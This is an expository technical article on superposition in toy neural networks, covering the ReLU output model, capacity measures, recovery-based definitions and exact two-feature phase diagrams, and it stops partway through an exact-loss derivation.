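# When a neural network gives a feature its own dimension, makes it share one, or drops it

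## The storage problem and the model used to study it

Superposition occurs when a neural network layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A layer of width m turns each input into m numbers, called its activations, which are the coordinates of a point in m-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input, such as a left-facing curve in a patch of an image, or the fact that a text is in French. If the layer stores a feature's value, later layers can use it. When there are more useful features than dimensions, a feature can have its own dimension, share dimensions with other features, or not be stored at all. In small trained models, the outcome depends on how rarely the feature occurs and how much it matters to the task.

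This subject is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a neural network computes by studying its weights and activations. Single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, and superposition is one explanation of why. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed superposition occurring in trained networks small enough for a reader to inspect every weight. Most of the group worked at the AI company Anthropic. Later theoretical work has largely kept their model.

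"Feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered calling any function of the input a feature, and also considered restricting the word to properties that people can understand. They instead defined a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and conceded that this is slightly circular. Their toy models avoid the problem of definition because the experimenter makes the data and each feature is one coordinate of the input vector.

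### Features as directions

To store feature i, a layer can assign it a direction, a vector Wᵢ of m numbers. If the features take the values x₁, x₂, …, the layer's activation vector is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. The best-known evidence for this picture comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models use for words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The picture remains a hypothesis about trained networks. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point to quantities in language models that vary along curved surfaces and to concepts that each take up several dimensions.

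If the directions are all perpendicular, a feature's value can be read back by projecting the activation vector onto its direction Wᵢ, because the other features contribute nothing. The directions need not line up with neurons. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features stored in two neurons, with both directions rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, but reversing the rotation recovers both values. So a feature has "its own dimension" when its direction is perpendicular to all the others, even if no neuron responds to that feature alone.

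A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, and a neural network probably has more features than that to represent. Elhage and colleagues observe that a language model might benefit from storing every person ever mentioned in writing, and that large models do contain information about little-known people, presumably more of them than the models have neurons. A layer with n features and m < n dimensions must either leave some features out or let some of their directions overlap.

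Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the second option with colour. Suppose a layer with two dimensions represents the amounts of red, green and blue along three directions of length 1, at 120 degrees to one another. A dark red (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink (1, 2/3, 2/3) are stored at the same point, so no method of reading the layer can tell them apart. However, if at most two of the three amounts are ever above zero, the point determines the colour. Whether features can share space therefore depends on which combinations of them occur.

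### The ReLU output model

Elhage and colleagues turned this into a trainable problem. The input x is a vector of n features. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The chance that it is non-zero, p = 1 − S, is its density. In most of the experiments all features have the same density, and they are independent of one another. The model compresses x into m numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

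```
h  = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)
```

W is a matrix with m rows and n columns, and its column i is the direction Wᵢ. The readout is "tied", meaning that the same matrix, transposed, does the decoding, so there is never any doubt about which direction belongs to which feature. The vector b holds one adjustable constant per feature, the bias. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. Written out for a single feature, the reconstruction is

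```
x′ᵢ = ReLU( ‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σ(j≠i) (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ )
```

The first term is the feature's own signal. The sum is the interference from every other active feature whose direction is not perpendicular to Wᵢ.

Training adjusts W and b to minimise the squared error, with each feature's error multiplied by its importance Iᵢ:

```
L = average over inputs of Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²
```

Importance stands in for how much a feature would help with a real task. In a network that sorts photographs by dog breed, a detector for floppy ears would have high importance.

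The bias serves two purposes. The first is to reconstruct dropped features, those whose vector Wᵢ has length about zero. The model outputs the same constant for such a feature on every input, and the best constant is the feature's average value. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, calculate the error that remains, which is p/3 − p²/4 per unit of importance when values are uniform on [0, 1]. The second purpose, removing small interference, is discussed below.

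### Why a linear model stores at most m features

Leave out the ReLU and the same architecture becomes a linear model, which serves as the baseline. Elhage and colleagues adapted an earlier result on linear networks to write its loss, up to a constant factor, as

```
L ∼ Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)²  +  Σ(i≠j) Iⱼ (Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²
```

They call the first sum feature benefit. The loss falls as a feature's vector approaches length 1. The second sum, interference, grows with the square of the overlap between two directions, so the overlap's sign makes no difference.

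In the linear model, interference adds at least as much to the loss as storing the extra features removes. Suppose there are twenty equally important features and five dimensions. Shi and colleagues quote a classical bound that n vectors of length 1 in m dimensions have a total squared overlap of at least n(n − m)/m, which here is 60. Storing five features perfectly and dropping the other fifteen gives a loss of 15 in the same units.

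Shorter vectors do not rescue the idea. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, give a two-line proof for equal importances, inputs that average zero, and no bias. Write A for WᵀW and λ₁, λ₂, … for its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches space along its own perpendicular axes. Compared with outputting zero every time, the model lowers the loss by a constant times

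```
p · Σᵢ (2λᵢ − λᵢ²)
```

Each term equals 1 − (1 − λᵢ)², so it is at most 1. Since A passes everything through m dimensions, at most m of the eigenvalues are nonzero. The total saving is therefore at most m features' worth, which the model reaches by giving m features their own dimensions. Overlapping directions can match this saving but not exceed it. For example, storing the combination (x₁ + x₂)/√2 in one dimension does as well as storing x₁ alone. When the features have unequal importances, the best choice is to store the m most important ones.

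The density p is a factor outside the sum, so making features rarer shrinks the linear model's loss but doesn't change the best W. This depends on the features being independent. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), where the features are correlated, the best linear solution follows the main directions of variation in the data, and even a ReLU model with fewer than six dimensions learns the same circular arrangement of overlapping features.

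### What the ReLU changes

The three colour directions are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has inner product −1/2. If only red is active, with value t, and the bias is zero, the readouts before the ReLU are t for red and −t/2 for both green and blue. In a linear model, both wrong values would add to the error. The ReLU sets them to zero, and, as Shi and colleagues point out, the reconstruction is then exact for any t. Two dimensions can therefore hold three features without error, as long as only one is active at a time. If all three are active with the same value, the vectors cancel and the model gives the same output as for an empty input.

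The general form appears in the loss on inputs with exactly one active feature, which Elhage and colleagues write as L₁. For an active feature with value 1 it is

```
Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))²  +  Σ(i≠j) Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²
```

The same two forces apply as before, but the overlap is now inside a ReLU. When only one feature is active, the interference term is exactly zero if Wⱼ·Wᵢ is negative and the bias is not positive, so negative interference adds nothing to the loss.

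Positive interference causes error, but a negative bias can remove it. Five directions spread evenly around a circle lie 72 degrees from their neighbours, so a feature with value 1 raises each neighbour's readout by about 0.31. A bias of −0.31 brings those readouts back to zero. The bias also lowers the readout of every active feature, and longer vectors can only partly compensate. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study features that are either 0 or 1, for which rescaling nearly corrects the problem. When values are spread over [0, 1], the correction is exact at only one value, and a weakly active feature can be read as zero.

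### Splitting the loss by the number of active features

How much all this helps depends on how often features are active together. Since each feature is independently non-zero with probability p, Elhage and colleagues split the loss by the number of active features:

```
L = Sⁿ L₀ + p Sⁿ⁻¹ L₁ + p² Sⁿ⁻² L₂ + … + pⁿ Lₙ
```

Lₖ is the loss on inputs with exactly k active features. L₀, the loss on the empty input, only penalizes positive biases. The weight on Lₖ contains a factor of pᵏ, so L₀ and L₁ dominate as S approaches 1. For n = 20, the shares of inputs are as follows.

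| Density p | No feature active | One active | Two or more active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 99.2% |
| 0.1 | 12.2% | 27.0% | 60.8% |
| 0.03 | 54.4% | 33.6% | 12.0% |
| 0.01 | 81.8% | 16.5% | 1.7% |
| 0.001 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0.02% |

At a density of 0.3, nearly every input has several active features, so the one-feature case, where negative interference does no harm, rarely occurs. At a density of 0.01, about nine in ten inputs with any active features have exactly one.

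Guo and colleagues start from m dedicated features and add one more, pointing exactly opposite to one of those already stored, so that the two form an antipodal pair. This removes the loss from dropping the extra feature, which is proportional to p for small p. It adds error only when both members of the pair are active, which happens with probability p². So when features are independent and rare enough, storing only m of them is never the best solution of the ReLU model.

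### The first experiment

Elhage and colleagues first tested this with n = 20 features and m = 5 dimensions, giving feature i an importance of 0.7 to the power i. The twentieth feature therefore has about one nine-hundredth of the weight of the first, and the top five together hold about 83 percent of the total. The researchers trained one linear model and several ReLU models at different sparsities, then measured the length of each feature's vector and how much the other vectors overlapped with it.

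The linear model stored the five most important features. With dense inputs (p = 1), the ReLU model did the same. Its WᵀW was an identity matrix on those five features and zero elsewhere. Its biases were zero for the stored features and equal to the average value of each dropped feature.

As sparsity rose, the ReLU models stored more than five features. At first, the additional features formed antipodal pairs with the less important of the stored features, while the most important ones kept their own dimensions. The loss would lead us to expect this order. When both features in a pair are active, the loss weights each feature's error by its importance, so a new feature adds the least loss when it is paired with the least important feature that already has a dimension. At high sparsity, every feature overlapped with others, more crowded arrangements replaced the pairs, and positive interference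 and negative biases appeared together.

A larger run, with 80 features in 20 dimensions and an importance of 0.9^i for feature i, gave essentially a rescaled version of the same picture. Readers can repeat the small experiment in *Toy Model of Superposition*, an interactive web version with densities from 1 down to 0.001.

### From the experiment to a phase diagram

Elhage and colleagues got the idea from these runs that a model either drops a feature, stores it in a shared direction, or gives it a dedicated dimension. The switches between these outcomes looked abrupt to them, and they asked whether "some kind of phase change" caused this. They used the term loosely to mean a discontinuous change.

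Physicists summarise such changes in a phase diagram. For water, the axes are temperature and pressure, and lines separate the regions where it is ice, liquid or steam. The diagram for a feature has density on one axis and the feature's relative importance V on the other, where V is its importance when every other feature has importance 1. Each point is a training problem, and its region shows whether the feature gets its own dimension, shares one or is dropped.

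The twenty-feature experiment cannot produce such a map, because its features all differ in importance, a change in sparsity affects all of them at once, and what happens to one depends on what happens to others. Elhage and colleagues therefore reduced the problem to two features and one dimension, and varied the importance of only one feature.

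## Telling the three outcomes apart

With two features in one dimension, W consists of two numbers, and a glance at them is usually enough to name the outcome. With hundreds of features, researchers need a rule that they can compute from the weights. Elhage and colleagues use the two measures from their twenty-feature experiment, the length of a feature's vector, ‖Wᵢ‖, and its overlap with all the other vectors, which they calculate as

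```
overlapᵢ = Σ(j≠i) (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²
```

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1, so each term is the squared projection of another feature's vector onto feature i's direction. The overlap is 0 when Wᵢ is perpendicular to every other feature's vector. When it is 1 or more, some group of other features can drive the readout of feature i as strongly as feature i itself does.

If a feature's vector has a length of about zero, the network has dropped the feature. Otherwise, the feature has its own dimension if its vector's overlap with the other features' vectors is about zero, and shares one if the overlap is larger.

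Training rarely brings a weight to exactly zero, so counting a feature as dropped when its weights are about zero requires a cut-off, and the choice of cut-off decides the borderline cases. Guo and colleagues avoid a cut-off by counting represented features with a participation ratio. For n feature vectors, the ratio lies between 1 and n, and it equals k when k vectors have the same length and the rest are zero. However, it gives one count for the whole layer and doesn't show whether a particular feature is represented.

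### Capacity

Length and overlap combine into a single number between 0 and 1:

```
Cᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / (‖Wᵢ‖² + overlapᵢ)
   = ‖Wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²
```

The sum in the second line runs over every feature, including i. Elhage and colleagues call the first form feature dimensionality, and Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call the second capacity. Multiplying the top and bottom of the first by ‖Wᵢ‖² gives the second. Both groups interpret the result as the fraction of a dimension that the feature occupies. Rotating W, or multiplying all of it by a nonzero constant, doesn't change any capacity. If Wᵢ is zero, the second form gives 0/0, and Scherlis and colleagues set the capacity to 0.

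The values are easy to work out by hand for simple arrangements, such as vectors of length 1 that overlap only with others in their own group.

- A feature perpendicular to all the others has overlap 0, so its capacity is 1/(1 + 0) = 1.
- In an antipodal pair, the inner product is −1 and the overlap is 1, which gives 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.
- In a triangle, each vector has inner product −1/2 with two others. The overlap is 2 × 1/4 = 1/2, and the capacity is 1/(3/2) = 2/3.
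- In a pentagon, each vector has two neighbours at 72 degrees, with inner product 0.309, and two others at 144 degrees, with inner product −0.809. The squares add up to 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 1.5, so the capacity is 1/2.5 = 2/5.

In all four cases, the capacity equals the number of dimensions the group spans divided by the number of features in it. This holds whenever the vectors in a group have equal length and spread evenly over the space they span. Two three-dimensional arrangements found in trained models also follow this rule: the tetrahedron and the square antiprism, which is a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees.

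| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Overlap | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular to all others | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 3/2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 5/3 | 3/8 |

### Why capacities add up to at most m

The capacities of a layer's features can't add up to more than the layer's number of dimensions. If they could, capacity would be a poor measure of the fraction of a dimension each feature gets. The reason for this limit is easiest to see from a second interpretation of capacity.

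Scherlis and colleagues show that when features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a feature's capacity Cᵢ is the squared correlation between xᵢ and its linear readout (WᵀWx)ᵢ, the value the model computes before adding the bias and applying the ReLU. Capacity is then the share of the feature's variance that this tied linear readout accounts for.

Some other linear combination of the m activations may do better than the tied one. Linear regression finds the best combination, and the share of variance that it accounts for is

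```
C̃ᵢ = Wᵢᵀ (WWᵀ)⁺ Wᵢ
```

where ⁺ means inverting the matrix only along the directions that W uses. Scherlis and colleagues propose C̃ᵢ as an alternative definition of capacity. They suspected that it corresponded to the best linear readout but had not checked the algebra; the standard regression formula confirms it. The C̃ᵢ are the diagonal entries of a projection matrix, and the diagonal of a projection matrix always adds up to the dimension of the space it projects onto. Here that dimension is the rank of W, the number of independent directions it uses, which is at most m. The tied readout can't beat the best one, so Cᵢ ≤ C̃ᵢ for every feature, and the capacities also add up to at most m. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, prove the inequality directly from W, so the bound needs no assumption about the data.

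Trained models come close to the limit. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 ReLU output models on 1,024 equally important features, with m between 16 and 512 and sparsity between 0 and 0.99. The capacities added up to about m across these settings, falling slightly short at high sparsity.

Both research groups show that when the capacities add up to exactly m, the stored features divide into sets that occupy mutually perpendicular subspaces. Within each set, the capacities add up to the dimension of the subspace, and each feature's capacity is proportional to its squared length. If three features of equal length form a set that fills a plane, each must therefore have a capacity of 2/3.

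This alone doesn't produce the neat fractions in the table. Scherlis and colleagues also prove that any list of numbers between 0 and 1 that adds up to m is the list of capacities of some W. A layer could give its features capacities of 0.61, 0.44, 0.87 and so on and still use its full capacity. The neat fractions seen in trained models are an experimental finding.

### The many forms of sharing

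Elhage and colleagues trained ReLU output models with n = 400 features and m = 30 dimensions. All features in a model had the same importance and the same sparsity, and the researchers varied the sparsity from run to run. A stored feature's vector has a length of about 1 and a dropped feature's has a length of about 0, so the sum of the squared lengths is roughly the number of stored features. Dividing m by this sum gives the average number of dimensions per stored feature.

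As sparsity rose, the average number of dimensions per stored feature stayed near 1, and then near 1/2 over a wide range of sparsities. At 1/2, the model was storing about 60 features as 30 antipodal pairs. The exact numbers of features (400) and dimensions (30) made little difference. As long as there were many more features than dimensions, doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of stored features.

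The capacities of individual features clustered at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8, which match the shared arrangements in the table, and at 0 for dropped features. Some expected values were missing. Five features in three dimensions might have shown up at 3/5, but the researchers saw points at 2/3 and 1/2 together. Five points spread over a sphere form a triangular bipyramid, which is a triangle in a plane plus an antipodal pair on the perpendicular axis. The triangle and the pair don't interfere with each other, so each feature in the triangle gets 2/3 of a dimension and each feature in the pair gets 1/2, for a total of 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3 dimensions.

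Arrangements like these also solve the Thomson problem in physics, which is to find how mutually repelling electric charges settle on a sphere. The loss on inputs with one active feature has a similar form because it penalises vectors for pointing in similar directions. Even so, Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that the geometry was partly peculiar to their toy model. Two of them, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, later added that the clusters tended to be cleaner when more features competed for space and when training ran longer.

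"Shared" covers many different arrangements, with capacities anywhere between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues compare this with ice, which has several crystal forms that a simple diagram of ice, water and steam leaves out. A phase diagram with three regions similarly leaves out changes between the shared arrangements, such as the change from antipodal pairs to pentagons.

### Where capacity misleads

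The formula squares every inner product, so capacity does not distinguish vectors that point in opposite directions from vectors that point in the same direction. For two features in one dimension, W = (1, −1) is the antipodal pair, and each feature has capacity 1/2. With W = (1/√2, 1/√2), each squared length is 1/2 and each squared inner product is 1/4, so each feature's capacity is (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/4), also 1/2. But the hidden value is now (x₁ + x₂)/√2, and the readout returns the average of x₁ and x₂ for both features. An input with only the first feature active therefore gives the same output as one with only the second active at the same value.

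Training problems do lead to this solution. In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind worked out the exact loss of the two-feature model without biases. He found that the loss has a minimum near (1/√2, 1/√2) when inputs are dense and both features are important, and called this the "confused feature" regime. Elhage and colleagues replied that they hadn't realised this could happen without correlated features.

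Dense inputs cause a different problem when many features are equally important. Suppose all 400 features are always active, with values uniform on [0, 1]. The model can store 30 of them in their own dimensions, or 30 perpendicular mixtures of all 400. With suitable biases, the mixtures' readouts stay close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.08, so the ReLU hardly ever changes them and the model is effectively linear. As in the linear model, rotated mixtures then do as well as the original features.

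Elhage and colleagues give this as the reason their plot had no cluster at 1, although the dense runs averaged one dimension per feature. For a typical rotation, the average capacity of a single feature is 30/400, or 0.075. The layer average suggests that the model has 30 dedicated features, but the individual capacities show that it barely stores any of the 400. Both numbers are correct, because the layer keeps 30 dimensions' worth of information about combinations of features, not about any one feature.

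A capacity near zero is ambiguous too, because the feature may be dropped or may share dimensions with many others. A feature is dropped if, for example, its vector has length 0.1 and other features already fill all m dimensions with perpendicular vectors of length 1. Its overlap is then 1 and its capacity is 0.01/1.01, or about 0.01. But when 160 features share 20 dimensions equally, none can have a capacity above 20/160 = 0.125, however long its vector is. Bal (2026, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*) trained such a model and found that all 160 features scored about 0.08 on a close variant of the measure, although their squared lengths averaged about 1.40.

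Using capacity alone can also make a dropped feature look like it has its own dimension. For example, a vector of length 0.01 that happens to be perpendicular to all the others has an overlap of 0 and therefore a capacity of 1. Sorting features into the three outcomes requires both length and capacity.

### Recovery as the test

All these measures describe the weights. They leave out whether anything can get the feature's value back out of the layer, which is the reason for storing it. Shi and colleagues therefore use a definition that adds recovery to geometry, which they take from *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

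1. Each feature's vector has a nonzero inner product with that of at least one other feature in the set.
2. A single decoder, meaning a function from the m activations to estimates of the features, reads every feature in the set back with an R² of at least 1 − ε, where ε is a tolerance fixed in advance.

R² compares the decoder's error with the feature's own variance:

```
R²ᵢ = 1 − (mean squared error on feature i) / (variance of xᵢ)
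```

The score for recovering a feature is 1 if the decoder recovers it perfectly and 0 if the decoder always guesses the feature's average. Shi and colleagues distinguish linear superposition, where a linear decoder (with an added constant) recovers the feature well enough, from non-linear superposition, where only a non-linear decoder does.

They illustrate the difference with two independent features that are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The encoder is the antipodal W = (1, −1), so the hidden value is h = x₁ − x₂. The ReLU decoder estimates the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). It errs only when both features are active, with probability p², because h is then 0 and both read as absent. Since each feature has variance p(1 − p),

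```
R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)
```

At p = 0.1 the result is 0.89, and at p = 0.01 it is 0.99. The best linear decoder gets exactly 1/2 at every density, because the squared correlation between x₁ and h is always 1/2. This equals each feature's capacity in the pair, as the regression argument implies. When features are uncorrelated with equal variance and their capacities sum to exactly m, each feature's capacity is the best R² any linear decoder can reach for it. A linear test with a tolerance of 0.1 would count the features in every shared arrangement in the table as unstored.

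Shi and colleagues use the example to warn that a low score on a linear probe does not necessarily mean a feature is absent. A linear probe is a linear decoder trained to predict some property from a network's activations, and researchers often use one to test whether the network represents that property.

### Which verdicts change

Dedicated and dropped features mostly keep their labels under the recovery definition. A dedicated feature fails the first condition, and a linear decoder recovers it perfectly. If a dropped feature's vector has length exactly zero and the features are independent, no decoder can do better than guessing its average value.

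By geometry, the antipodal pair is shared at every density, but by recovery its classification depends on the density and the tolerance. With ε = 0.1 and a ReLU decoder, the pair in the example counts as superposition only if p is at most 1/11. At p = 1/2, the same decoder does no better than a constant guess (R² = 0). Two trained models can therefore have the same weights and capacities while only one stores usable features, because their input densities differ.

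If the features in the confused pair (1/√2, 1/√2) are independent and have the same distribution, the best estimate of either one is, by symmetry, half their sum. That estimate has an R² of exactly 1/2, and no decoder can do better, however sparse the features are. But if the two features always take the same value, half their sum recovers both exactly. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* generalizes this case. When correlated features vary together along at most m independent directions, overlapping vectors can reinforce one another's signals, and the layer can keep all the information about more than m features. Capacity doesn't reflect these correlations, because it depends only on W.

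The dense mixtures also fail. With 400 features and 30 dimensions, the best linear readout accounts for 7.5 percent of a feature's variance on average. Thinly spread features can still pass with a capacity near 0.1 if they are rare enough for a non-linear decoder to remove most of the interference.

The recovery definition also has a weakness. Its verdict depends on which decoders it allows, so the test is useful only when it specifies the decoder. For the perpendicular vector of length 0.01, the tied readout multiplies the feature's value by 0.0001, so the feature is effectively missing for the model, but a decoder that is free to rescale reads it perfectly. With no restriction on the decoder, the test rules out almost nothing. A single dimension with W = (1, 1/2, 1/4, …) records features that are 0 or 1 as the binary digits of one number, and a suitable decoder can read back every digit.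 Shi and colleagues note that without a limit on numerical precision, the number of dimensions alone does not limit how many messages a layer can hold.

For the toy models, the obvious choice is the model's own readout, but published phase diagrams classify features by geometry. Elhage and colleagues plot whether a feature has a vector and whether that vector overlaps others, and Scherlis and colleagues plot capacity. The shared region of either kind of diagram can therefore include both pairs that the model reads back almost perfectly and pairs that it can't tell apart. With two features and one dimension, the sign of W₁W₂ distinguishes these cases. If it is negative, the features are antipodal and become readable as they grow rarer. If it is positive, they point in the same direction, and the model can't tell an independent, identically distributed pair apart at any density.

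## The smallest phase diagrams, worked out exactly

With two features and one dimension, W has two entries, and Elhage and colleagues consider three natural ways to set them. W = (1, 0) stores the first feature and drops the second, which they call the extra feature. W = (0, 1) does the reverse. W = (1, −1) stores both as an antipodal pair. For each density p and importance V, one can calculate which of the three has the lowest loss. Elhage and colleagues call this a "toy model of the toy model" because it compares three fixed settings without training.

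Their formulas are in a notebook that accompanies the paper. The derivation below is independent of the notebook. It starts from the loss and the input distribution, and it keeps both biases at zero until the section on biases.

### Two features in one dimension

An active feature has a value x drawn uniformly from [0, 1], so x² averages 1/3. Since a feature is active with probability p, the average of x² over all inputs is p/3. A model without biases outputs zero for a feature it drops, so its squared error on that feature is x². The model reconstructs the other feature perfectly, so its expected loss is p/3 if it drops the first feature and Vp/3 if it drops the extra one.

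For the antipodal pair, the hidden value is h = x₁ − x₂ and the two readouts are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If at most one feature is active, both readouts are correct. Suppose instead that x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3. The readouts are 0.5 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.3. In general, when both features are active, both errors equal the smaller of the two values. The smaller of two independent uniform values exceeds t with probability (1 − t)², so its average square is

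```
∫₀¹ 2t (1 − t)² dt = 1/6
```

Both features are active with probability p², and the two errors count with weights 1 and V. The three losses are

```
W = (1, 0)    drop the extra feature    V p / 3
W = (0, 1)    drop the first feature    p / 3
W = (1, −1)   antipodal pair            p² (1 + V) / 6
```

When V is below 1, dropping the first feature is always worse than dropping the extra one, so the contest is between (1, 0) and the pair. Setting their losses equal gives the boundary

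```
p = 2V / (1 + V)      for V < 1
```

The pair wins below this density, and the model does better to drop the extra feature above it. When V is above 1, the pair competes with (0, 1), which gives the extra feature the only dimension. The boundary is then

```
p = 2 / (1 + V)       for V > 1
```

Replacing V with 1/V in one formula gives the other, because only the ratio of the two importances matters and the features are otherwise interchangeable. The two curves meet at V = 1 and p = 1, where all three solutions have the same loss. This is a triple point, the physics term for a point where three regions of a phase diagram meet.

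For example, when V = 0.5, dropping the extra feature and having the pair share a dimension give equal loss at p = 2/3. At p = 0.9, dropping has the lower loss (0.150 versus 0.203), and at p = 0.5, sharing does (0.063 versus 0.083).

The boundary depends on how much loss results from a collision, which is an input on which both features are active. Shi and colleagues make the same comparison for equally important features whose values are 0 or 1. Dropping one feature gives a loss of p and sharing gives 2p², so sharing is better only if p is below 1/2. With uniform values and V = 1, sharing is better at every density below 1. The results differ because a collision between on/off features makes both read as absent, which adds as much loss for each feature as dropping it would. With uniform values, a collision adds an average loss of 1/6 for each feature, half of the 1/3 from dropping it.

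### Why the best solution jumps

When V = 0.5, (1, 0) has the lowest loss, p/6, from p = 1 down to p = 2/3. Below 2/3, where inputs are sparser, the pair has the lowest loss, p²/4. Both losses equal 0.111 at p = 2/3, so the lowest loss is continuous there. As p falls past this point, the slope of the lowest loss jumps from 1/6 to 1/3, and the extra feature's weight jumps from 0 to −1.

Elhage and colleagues argue that the theoretical model has a first-order phase change. For each fixed setting of the weights, the loss is a smooth function of p and V. The lowest loss has a kink where two of these functions cross, and the best weights switch there from one setting to the other.

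The argument assumes that the model has only these settings to choose from. If intermediate weights gave an equally low loss, the optimum could move gradually from one setting to the other instead of jumping. On the straight line between the two settings at p = 2/3, the loss rises only slightly, from 0.111 at either end to 0.116 at W = (1, −1/2). Because the rise is so small, slight adjustments to the weights matter near the boundary.

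### A bias for the dropped feature

In the full ReLU output model, the bias supplies a dropped feature's average value, p/2. This lowers the cost of dropping the extra feature from Vp/3 to

```
V (p/3 − p²/4)
```

If the pair keeps its biases at zero, equating this with p²(1 + V)/6 gives new boundaries:

```
p = 4V / (2 + 5V)     for V < 1
p = 4 / (5 + 2V)      for V > 1
```

At V = 1, both give p = 4/7 (about 0.571). The triple point has moved from a density of 1 to 4/7, so sharing now requires a density below that even when the two features matter equally. At higher densities, the model keeps whichever feature matters more, and the extra feature goes straight from dropped to dedicated as V passes 1.

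The bias changes the verdict in the example. With V = 0.5, the losses are:

| Density p | Drop the extra feature, no bias | Drop it, with bias p/2 | Antipodal pair, no bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.150 | 0.049 | 0.203 |
| 0.7 | 0.117 | 0.055 | 0.123 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.052 | 0.063 |
| 0.3 | 0.050 | 0.039 | 0.023 |
| 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.003 |

Adding a bias lowers the crossing between sharing and dropping from p = 2/3 to p = 4/9, so at p = 0.5 the better option changes from sharing to dropping.

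For rare features the correction is small, since p²/4 is much less than p/3. At V = 0.1, it moves the boundary only from p = 0.18 to p = 0.16. So the two versions of the diagram agree closely in the sparse, low-importance corner and disagree most where inputs are dense and the features matter about equally.

These boundaries with a bias were calculated from the definitions and do not appear in Elhage and colleagues' paper, which specifies its three candidates by W alone. We can't tell from the paper's text whether the formulas in the notebook give a dropped feature a bias, and therefore which of the two boundaries the published theoretical diagram shows.

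Fixing the pair's biases at zero also overstates its loss. In a collision both of its readouts are too low, so a small positive bias always reduces the loss, although it adds some error on empty inputs. With weights of exactly 1 and −1 and V = 1, minimising numerically over the bias lowers the pair's loss at p = 4/7 by about 12 percent. This moves the crossing with the dropped solution from p = 0.571 to about 0.63. The simple formulas therefore give the shape of the boundary but not its exact position.

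### The trained diagram

Elhage and colleagues then trained the real model, biases included, across the same two axes. The first feature had importance 1. The extra feature's importance ran from 0.1 to 10, and the density of both ran from 1 down to 0.01. At each point they trained ten models and averaged the results of all but the one with the highest loss. They coloured each point by the length of the extra feature's vector and by its overlap with the other feature.

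The trained diagram has the same three regions as the theoretical one. The extra feature shares the dimension only when inputs are sparse enough, and the required sparsity depends on the feature's relative importance. Elhage and colleagues report that the length and overlap of the best weights change discontinuously in both diagrams. The trained diagram is blurry around the triple point, though.

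Averaging alone could cause some blur. If five of the nine remaining models form a pair and four drop the extra feature, the average length is about 0.56, which no single model has. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) avoided this in a later replication by training ten models for each point and keeping only the one with the lowest loss. They trained these ordinary undivided models as the baseline for *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, which studies networks that send each input to one of several small sub-networks. With V from 0.1 to 3 and sparsity from 0.1 to 1, they still saw a clear phase change in every undivided case they tried: two features in one dimension, three in one, and three in two.

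Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, and Tom McGrath both reproduced the original diagrams from an early draft of the paper. Sachan replicated all the plots in this part of the paper and found that the diagrams look quite different with other activation functions.

*Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization*, a personal blog post mainly about penalising large weights during training, reports a reproduction that fits less well. Its model has no biases, and V runs from 0 to 5. The trained diagram was noisy and matched the calculated one only roughly. Two choices could explain part of the mismatch. The post's list of candidate solutions includes none in which both weights have the same sign, although storing two features in the same direction is often better than storing them as an antipodal pair when the model has no biases. Its colours also depend on the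 sizes of the two weights and not on their signs, so these two arrangements look the same.

### The exact loss without biases

McGrath's exact loss, which revealed the confused-feature regime, covers every choice of W₁ and W₂ instead of three candidates. He derives it by treating a feature's zero values as an infinitely narrow spike in its distribution, and by removing the ReLU and integrating only over the inputs for which its argument is positive.

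The surface is simplest when the two weights have the same sign. Both readouts are then sums of numbers that are never negative, so the ReLU never acts and the loss is

```
L = (p/3) [ (1 − W₁²)² + W₁²W₂² + V (1 − W₂²)² + V W₁²W₂² ]
    − (p²/2) W₁W₂ [ (1 − W₁²) + V (1 − W₂²) ]
```

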